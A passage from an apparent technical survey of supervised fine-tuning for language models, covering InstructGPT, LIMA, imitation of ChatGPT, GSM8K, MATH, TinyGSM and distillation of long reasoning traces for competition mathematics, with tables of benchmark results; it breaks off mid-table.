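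The 73.4% figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT also drew on rankings for 33,207 prompts, 80% of them from customers, and on another 31,144 customer prompts during reinforcement learning. All the test prompts came from customers, but only 11% of the prompts in the supervised data did. InstructGPT also started from a different supervised model, trained for two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in, rather than from the one it beat. Nobody in this study spent the same human effort on more demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the gap they would have closed.

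Automatic tests of the models with 175 billion weights give a more mixed picture:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | With RL | With RL and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

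TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The supervised model gave true answers to 51.5% of them, up from 28.4% for GPT-3, but nearly half of those true answers were uninformative. Reinforcement learning greatly improved these results, though by less with some other prompts. It also hurt reading and translation more than supervised fine-tuning did, until the researchers added pretraining text.

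Fine-tuning the largest supervised model took about 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took about 1.6%.

### LIMA: a thousand examples

A model may need fewer than InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from online forums and guides such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The answers were also longer than most of InstructGPT's demonstrations, with those from wikiHow averaging 1,811 tokens.

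"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,000 examples generated by another language model.

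Smaller experiments support the idea that format is quick to learn. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. When they trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA on Stack Exchange data, using up to 16 times as many examples brought no improvement, but filtering the training answers for quality raised ChatGPT's average rating of the model's output by half a point on a six-point scale. Like the InstructGPT team, they saw answers improve while perplexity on held-out text got worse, so they chose the final model by reading its answers.

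The Alpaca comparison is the best controlled, because both models started from the same weights. It shows that a few carefully chosen examples can beat many poorer ones. The comparison with DaVinci003 is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning is necessary, since that model had a different base. None of these preference tests measured knowledge directly, because a rater can like an answer without checking its facts.

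### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked ratings of this kind against tests of ability in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way, using up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

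Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the model trained on the most imitation data 81%, and ChatGPT, answering a second time, 83%. But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the imitation models were no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model improved the scores, but adding more imitation data did not.

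The team also tried a narrower dataset. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. These are the percentages of correct answers on that test, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Base model | No fine-tuning | General ChatGPT conversations | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
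| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

With the narrow data, the larger model closed nearly two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. It probably got better at recalling facts it had already learned and at answering briefly, since 6,000 generated questions seem unlikely to have covered many of the facts in the test. Answer length may also explain the falls in the middle column. The test counts only exact matches, so a model trained to chat may lose points for wordy answers even if it has retained the fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks.

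The study is strong evidence that raters can mistake style for ability, but weaker evidence about what imitation can achieve, because it covered small models, one teacher and fairly simple ways of collecting data. Distillation later worked much better for mathematics, with long reasoning traces and stronger base models.

Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning helps it use them. They therefore warned that training a model on answers that go beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

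### What counts as superficial

Later work has questioned how much LIMA proved. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that although a few examples or a good prompt can make a model behave like an assistant up to a point, this doesn't show how much of the usual training is superficial. The paper tries to measure the superficial part separately from the rest.

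*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is too vague to settle because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no exact meaning. Its supporters have also relied on different kinds of evidence. Some count the training examples needed, some count the weights that must change, and others show that a prompt is enough without any training. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

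Because the hypothesis is vague, its supporters and critics could interpret the same result differently. The small Llama model in the first section solved many more AIME problems within 64 attempts than in one. If fine-tuning made it solve all of those at the first attempt, a supporter could say that the model already had the ability, and a critic could say that reliability is most of what we mean by ability. LIMA's ratings of advice, recipes and stories can't be used to settle this disagreement. Tasks with checkable answers are a better test, provided that researchers also measure what the base model can do with several attempts and a good prompt.

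### Supervised fine-tuning in 2026

As in InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning still standardly comes after pretraining and before preference training and reinforcement learning. One reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. If a base model replies to a question with more questions, there are few useful answers to reward, and a modest number of demonstrations can teach it to answer instead.

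OpenAI, meanwhile, is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. According to its *Deprecations* page, on 7 May 2026 the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It has already set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

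The notice gives no reason. A customer who quoted OpenAI's email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether the company wanted to save money. The closure doesn't affect open-weight models, which developers can download and fine-tune on their own or rented machines.

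## GSM8K: word problems that take several steps

InstructGPT's demonstrations were mostly short, and contractors judged the model's answers by preference. In arithmetic, by contrast, one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that plain fine-tuning struggles when a problem takes several steps, even with a model of GPT-3's size.

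### The problems and the calculator

Their dataset, GSM8K, has about 8,500 school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Many earlier datasets reused a few templates, so a model could do well on held-out problems by recognising the pattern. To avoid this, Cobbe and colleagues told their contractors not to reuse settings or templates, and checked how similar the problems were. Other contractors then solved the problems again. In a final check, contractors still disagreed on the answers to 1.7% of the problems, so even a perfect model might score only about 98%.

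Here is one of the problems, slightly reworded, with its solution:

Problem: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat?

Solution: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

GPT-3 often miscalculated, so the researchers added calculator annotations to the training solutions. Each annotation repeats a calculation between double angle brackets, just before its result. During training, the annotations are treated as ordinary tokens. During testing, when the model writes an annotation up to the equals sign, a program calculates the result and inserts it in place of the tokens the model would have written.

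The model still has to choose which calculations the calculator does. In one test problem, three German shepherds eat 5 kilograms of food each per day and two bulldogs eat 3 kilograms each, and the question is how much food they need for a week. The answer is 147 kilograms. The largest fine-tuned model calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21, added them and answered 56. Its arithmetic was right, but it hadn't multiplied by the number of dogs of each breed.

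### Fine-tuning GPT-3

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 3 to 175 billion weights for 20 epochs, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They graded one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token at every position. The model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems. The largest appears to have solved roughly a third, since OpenAI described a system that scored 55% as nearly twice as accurate, and the extrapolation below implies about 35%.

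The researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the problems, assuming every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. That is about 57,000 times as many weights as the largest GPT-3 has. The solve rate also depended on the amount of training data, but the relationship wasn't a straight line they could extend. They guessed that the largest model would need at least 100 times as many training problems, or about 750,000, to reach 80%.

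The 6-billion-weight model scored 20.6% when fine-tuned to write out its steps, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation before answering and reuse earlier results. Part of the drop may also come from losing the calculator, because an answer without steps contains no calculations to annotate.

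### One guess or a hundred

The researchers also trained the 6-billion-weight model for 100 epochs, testing it along the way. Its success rate on a single guess rose more or less steadily, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found the same thing with Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to answer competition problems without writing any steps. These are the percentages of problems solved at least once:

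| Epoch | 1 guess | 16 guesses | 256 guesses | About 4,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

(Some of the successes in the last column are probably luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers.)

With only one problem, this couldn't happen. If the model gives a right answer with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N guesses is

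1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which rises whenever p does. With several problems, the average can go the other way. Suppose a model starts with p = 0.1 on each of two problems, and further training changes this to 0.5 on one and 0.001 on the other. Success on one guess rises from 10% to 25%. Success within 100 guesses falls from almost 100% to 55%, because the model has nearly given up on the second problem.

Cross-entropy training produces this kind of change because it raises the probability of one written solution per problem and lowers the probability of all others, including correct ones. After many passes over the same 7,500 solutions, the model also becomes very confident on new problems, whether or not it is right. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the probability of the model's most likely answers, which rose with each epoch although many of those answers were wrong. *Confident in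 a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that fine-tuning often raised a model's confidence from one epoch to the next while the quality of its output fell.

The loss formula only partly explains the model's overconfidence. In the GSM8K experiment, the loss on the test problems soon began to rise, so the formula penalised overconfidence there. But training uses only the loss on the training problems, where confidence is justified because the model has memorised the solutions. Stopping training early avoids much of the resulting harm.

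Chen and colleagues also tried a different loss, −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ), where p is now the probability of the training answer. With N = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With a larger N, the gradient almost disappears once p passes about 1/N, so the model stops becoming more confident. When they trained on written solutions using an approximation of this loss with N = 64, the model solved 64.3% of problems within 64 guesses after five epochs, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy. With a single guess, it solved 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy. The best loss therefore depends on how many answers will be sampled. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) treats this loss as one case of a more general method.

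Cross-entropy training itself did much less harm when the training data included written solutions. The share of problems solved within 64 guesses rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell by less than one percentage point.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a solution is right 95% of the time and the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting all t steps right is then 0.95ᵗ, which is 90% for two steps, 81% for four and 66% for eight. To solve 80% of eight-step problems, the model would need to get 97.2% of steps right.

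The same formula also makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around to find the longest task a model can finish with a given chance of success s:

number of steps = ln s / ln p

where p is the accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, a model with 95% accuracy can manage about 14 steps, and one with 99% can manage about 69.

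The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to be right, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true. Some problems are harder than others. If steps are right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but the model solves 70% of eight-step problems instead of 66%. Flawed reasoning also sometimes leads to the right answer.

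Accuracy can also fall as an answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, and using a larger model didn't solve this. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before each answer did not have this problem.

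A model that generates text token by token can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, although Cobbe and colleagues wrote that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". A model is unlikely to learn to do this from GSM8K's tidy solutions. Later reasoning traces often include such corrections.

Teacher forcing is one possible reason for accuracy to fall after a mistake, because the model never trains on text that contains its own errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) points out that people often confuse it with the accumulation of errors that it can cause. The 95% example has no exposure bias, since accuracy stays the same whatever came before, but a third of the eight-step solutions still fail. Exposure bias would make the later steps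 less accurate and bring the share of correct solutions below 66%.

How much worse is harder to say. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used a result from research on imitation to set limits. If a model's average error per step is ε when it continues from correct text, its total error R over T steps of its own text satisfies

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

For eight steps and an error of 0.05, the total ranges from 0.4, if mistakes have no effect on later steps, to 3.2, if errors keep growing with every step. Arora and colleagues found that errors grew almost in proportion to the square of the length when GPT-2 continued passages from Wikipedia. They used another version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as the standard of comparison, and noted that researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. None of these studies measured how many of GPT-3's failures on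 GSM8K came from exposure bias.

### Choosing among a hundred solutions

A model that fails in one attempt at a problem may succeed within a hundred, so Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, the verifier, to pick out the correct solutions. They fine-tuned the first model for only two epochs, stopping while its solutions were still varied, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained the verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

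With 6 billion weights in each model, this method slightly beat the fine-tuned model with 175 billion, a gain equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in size. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the largest. The verifier also helped only when it had enough training problems, and results got worse beyond 400 candidates, probably because the verifier gave some wrong solutions high scores. The best system reached 55%, on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to OpenAI.

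### MATH

Fine-tuning had done even worse on harder problems. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a full solution. They pretrained GPT-2 models further on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, then fine-tuned them. The model with 0.1 billion weights solved 5.4% of the test problems, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 6.9%. GPT-3 with 13 billion weights, fine-tuned without the extra pretraining, solved 5.6%, so the exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in size.

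On MATH, writing out a solution before answering lowered the score of the largest GPT-2 from 6.9% to 5.3%, the opposite of the effect on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes caused errors in the rest of the solution. Training on the solutions still helped slightly when the model answered directly, since a model trained only on final answers scored 6.3%, compared with 6.9%.

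A student who disliked mathematics solved 40% of a sample of 20 problems. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the trend in model size and estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ weights to do as well. But the small Llama model in the first section, with about 3 billion weights, solves 37% of a 500-problem subset in one attempt. The estimate was far too high because it held the training data and methods fixed.

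### Better data, same loss

*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 97.0% on GSM8K when it wrote its solutions as programs. Nearly 2% of the problems have faults, so this score leaves almost no room to rank better models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and too similarly to tell apart. They studied 60 benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found high saturation in nearly half of the 60.

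High scores might still reflect familiarity with the type of problem. In 2024, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to similar problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, using newly written remarks. The drop almost disappeared when the paper excluded questions whose remarks a sensible reader might have taken into account. Only 117 of 945 questions remained, too few to rule out a small effect.

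*TinyGSM* is the best evidence on how much of the original shortfall came from the data. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million variations on the GSM8K training problems, with solutions in Python. Fine-tuning on these raised the score of Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, from 44.6% to 68.2%. This is about twice the score of the fine-tuned GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights. The loss was still next-token cross-entropy, and the researchers did not check that the solutions were correct.

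Phi-1.5 was a newer model than GPT-3, so better pretraining could explain some of the difference. But a network of the same size trained from random weights, without pretraining, reached 57.3% on the same data. Most of the gap between GPT-3 and 80% therefore seems to have come from having only 7,500 demonstrations, not from the loss or the number of weights. Cobbe and colleagues' guess that 100 times more data would be needed now looks much more sensible than their figure of 10¹⁶ weights.

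"Data" here includes several changes, though. The training set had about 1,600 times as many examples, Python did all the arithmetic, and the solutions came from a model that already scored 77.4% on GSM8K. The new problems also closely resembled GSM8K's training set, and therefore its test set. But Liu and colleagues found very little direct overlap with the test problems, and the fine-tuned model scored 75.6% on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems with confusing variations.

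The gains from more data of this kind were also shrinking, since the last third of the 12.3 million problems added little. Even so, a version of the model solved 94% of the test problems within 32 guesses. A verifier of the same size, trained on right and wrong solutions to the original 7,500 problems, raised the score from 68.2% to 81.5%, closing about half the gap to 94%.

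## Competition mathematics: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces

The 12 million solutions in TinyGSM were short programs. From early 2025, developers could train on much richer demonstrations, the reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. These models write thousands of tokens before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and starting again after a mistake. Users could read the traces, so other developers collected them and fine-tuned smaller models on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation.

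Most of the studies measured progress on AIME. The 2024 contest has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can do the grading. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### A thousand traces or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They selected most of their 1,000 training examples by discarding questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then drawing from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems).

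They also made the model reason for longer with a method they named budget forcing. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the program replaces it with the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and found the third. Budget forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 examples. It proposes, as LIMA did for chat, that a few good traces can draw out competition-level reasoning if the model has already learned the mathematics in pretraining.

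Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, worked at the other end of the scale. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, typically with 31,600 examples each, to find the best recipe. They then used it to build a set of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science. These are the scores of four successive models, each with 7 billion weights:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
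|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| About 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

The last model beat s1 on AIME 2024 with less than a quarter of the weights. The final step increased the number of examples by 20% and the AIME 2025 score by nearly 15 points, a gain that the extra examples alone can't explain. The final recipe used a different teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which produced better training data than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the tests. It also used many answers to each question.

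Filtering out wrong answers did not significantly improve results. This fits the s1 result, since a grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 training set as correct.

Guha and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose their recipe and held out AIME 2025. Their model scored lower on AIME 2025, probably because the problems were harder for models of this kind, not because of overfitting. The 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1 has nearly the same gap, scoring 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 38.0% on AIME 2025.

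### Which problems become solvable

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked at individual problems instead of the average. They sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four tiers, according to which models could solve them:

| Tier | Problems | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct succeeds more than half the time without further training |
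| Medium | 10 | Models fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces succeed more than half the time |
| Hard | 12 | All the remaining problems |
| Extremely hard | 4 | Every model succeeds less than 10% of the time |

(They didn't apply the last rule strictly, because STILL-3, a model that can run Python code, averaged 25% on those four problems.)

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100 to 20,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, using only those with correct answers. Each run made five passes over its data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over at least eight attempts per problem. The last four rows show models from other developers.

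| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 traces | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
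| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker-32B) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2-32B) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

Some of these scores are well below published ones. Sun and colleagues measured s1 at 35.8%, while the original paper reported 50.0% even without budget forcing. The original score came from one answer to each of 30 problems, so it can easily be off by a few problems.

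On the medium tier, training on 1,000 traces raised accuracy from 13.8% to 93.4%. Some of this gain follows from the tier's definition, since a problem counts as medium only if similarly trained models usually solve it, so comparisons between training sets are more informative. A model trained only on algebra problems scored 91.6%, and one trained only on geometry scored 90.8%. The type of trace mattered much more than the topic. The model scored 58.8% after training on Gemini's traces for the s1 questions, and 91.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same questions, a version known as s1.1.

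Algebra problems can't have taught the model much geometry. They mostly taught it to explore at length and check its work often, an approach it could apply to mathematics it had already learned. For this tier, the evidence supports the LIMO hypothesis.

Accuracy on the hard tier rose more slowly, and the gain from doubling the data shrank. Going from 500 to 1,000 traces added 17 points, from 1,000 to 2,000 added 10, and from 5,000 to 10,000 added 4. Sun and colleagues describe the trend as logarithmic, but a logarithmic trend would add the same number of points with each doubling.

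They also describe a plateau at about 65%, but this rests mainly on one model, OpenThinker2. On 12 problems with eight attempts each, OpenThinker2 got 62 of 96 answers right and QwQ-32B got 68. A difference of six answers is weak evidence that fine-tuning has a ceiling that reinforcement learning can break through. The later OpenThoughts recipe also improved on OpenThinker2's at 7 billion parameters, so some of the plateau may have come from OpenThinker2's dataset.

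The two teams disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that choosing 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, reduced AIME scores by about 30% on average, and that all 59,000 did little better than their chosen 1,000. Sun and colleagues found almost no benefit from selection, even with the unfair advantage of choosing training problems that resembled the test problems. Overall accuracy was 56.0%, against 55.7% for a random mixture, and doubling the random mixture to 2,000 examples raised accuracy to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' comparison is more reliable on this point because it used 32 attempts per problem, but it covers only DeepSeek-R1's traces, and selection may matter more with a weaker teacher.

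### Why the hard problems stay hard

Long traces let a model correct some of its mistakes, but errors still accumulate, as they did on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues split one hard problem, about a triangle inside a circle, into four smaller questions. The s1.1 model answered them correctly 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product of these rates is 33%, close to the 37.5% of attempts in which it solved the whole problem. QwQ-32B always answered the first three questions correctly, answered the fourth correctly 87.5% of the time, and solved the whole problem in 75% of attempts.

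In another problem, about a tetrahedron, the main obstacle was one laborious volume calculation. LIMO's model never got it right, s1.1 got it right a quarter of the time, and QwQ-32B always did.

Models fine-tuned on 1,000 traces solved between 80% and 90% of all the problems at least once in 32 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% in eight attempts. Much of the difference between them is therefore in how reliably they solve problems, though the comparison favors the smaller models because they had more attempts.

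Almost no amount of fine-tuning data helped with the four extremely hard problems. In one of them, each corner of a regular octagon is red or blue with equal probability. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red.

The simplest solution counts the blue corners. A rotation fails if it puts a blue corner where there was already a blue one. With three blue corners, there are six ways to move one onto another, so at most six rotations fail for that reason, and the rotation that leaves everything in place fails too. That makes seven at most, and an octagon has eight rotations, so at least one always works. The same holds for fewer than three. With five or more blue corners, there aren't enough red places. Only the case of four needs careful counting, and 22 of its 70 colourings work. The total is

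1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 22 = 115

out of 256 colourings.

DeepSeek-R1 instead split the problem by angle of rotation. This approach requires correcting for colourings that work under several rotations, which the model failed to do correctly, and it answered 41 out of 256. When Sun and colleagues asked it only about the case of four blue corners, it correctly found 22. General advice to avoid heavy calculation did not help with the full problem. Telling the model to count arrangements of blue corners did help, because it could carry out the steps but had not found the right plan itself.

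They studied R1 because it was the teacher for most of these fine-tuned models. On medium problems, another language model judged about half of the fine-tuned models' solutions almost identical to R1's in strategy and the other half mostly similar, whatever area of mathematics the models had trained on. R1 solves the extremely hard problems only 9.4% of the time, so its solutions probably include few examples of the unusual approaches those problems need. The zeros in the table therefore show that imitating R1 did not teach the models to solve these problems, but better demonstrations might.

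These results also come from open models of early 2025. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a base model with 9 billion parameters, scored 75.8% on 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 before any further training, when it was only prompted to reason first. The strongest systems of late 2026 solve AIME problems routinely.

### When the student is too weak

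Fine-tuning on only 100 traces lowered the score of the model in the table above from 14.6% to 8.3%. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found the same effect in smaller models and with far more data. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's traces and averaged their accuracy on three mathematics tests.

After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B had only about a quarter of its original accuracy. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, though it recovered after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The smallest models never regained their original accuracy. After 220,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24% before fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%.

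Luo and colleagues think small models learn the style of long reasoning before the skill. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen answers that included a pause to reconsider rose from under 5% to about 75%. These answers were around 2,000 tokens longer than the rest, and longer answers give more chances for error.

To test this without the difficulty of contest problems, they made up arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these dropped by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The model repeatedly wrote "wait" and repeated equations but made similar mistakes each time. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because fine-tuning changed both the length and the quality of the reasoning.

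In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1.1, the 1,000 examples that had greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average score on four mathematics tests fell from 24.6% to 16.6%, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 10.5% to 3.9%. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting, because plain fine-tuning forces the model to copy long expert solutions token by token.

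Their alternative breaks each expert solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. Reinforcement learning rewards it for how closely that step matches the expert's:

R = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching elements and T is the total number in both steps. If the two steps have 40 and 60 elements and 35 match, the reward is 0.7. The reasoning before the step earns no reward, so the model can think in its own way. It also gets some credit even when it could never solve the whole problem, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward in that case.

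This method raised the average to 27.6%, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 28.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone left it at 24.5%.

Trace length probably doesn't fully explain why plain fine-tuning failed. When Deng and colleagues trained on R1's final written solutions without the reasoning that led to them, the model did just as badly, at 16.3%. The loss alone can't explain the failure either, because Guha and colleagues reached 69.0% on AIME 2024 by plain fine-tuning of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,200 times as many examples. A thousand long traces seem to be too few for a model of this size, at least when it starts so far behind its teacher.

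### Repeating the same traces

Collecting more traces costs money, so developers often train on the same ones several times. s1 made 5 passes over its data and LIMO made 15. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this is only a way to save money. They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200, with one example per step, and spent them either on many examples or on many passes over a few. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

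| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

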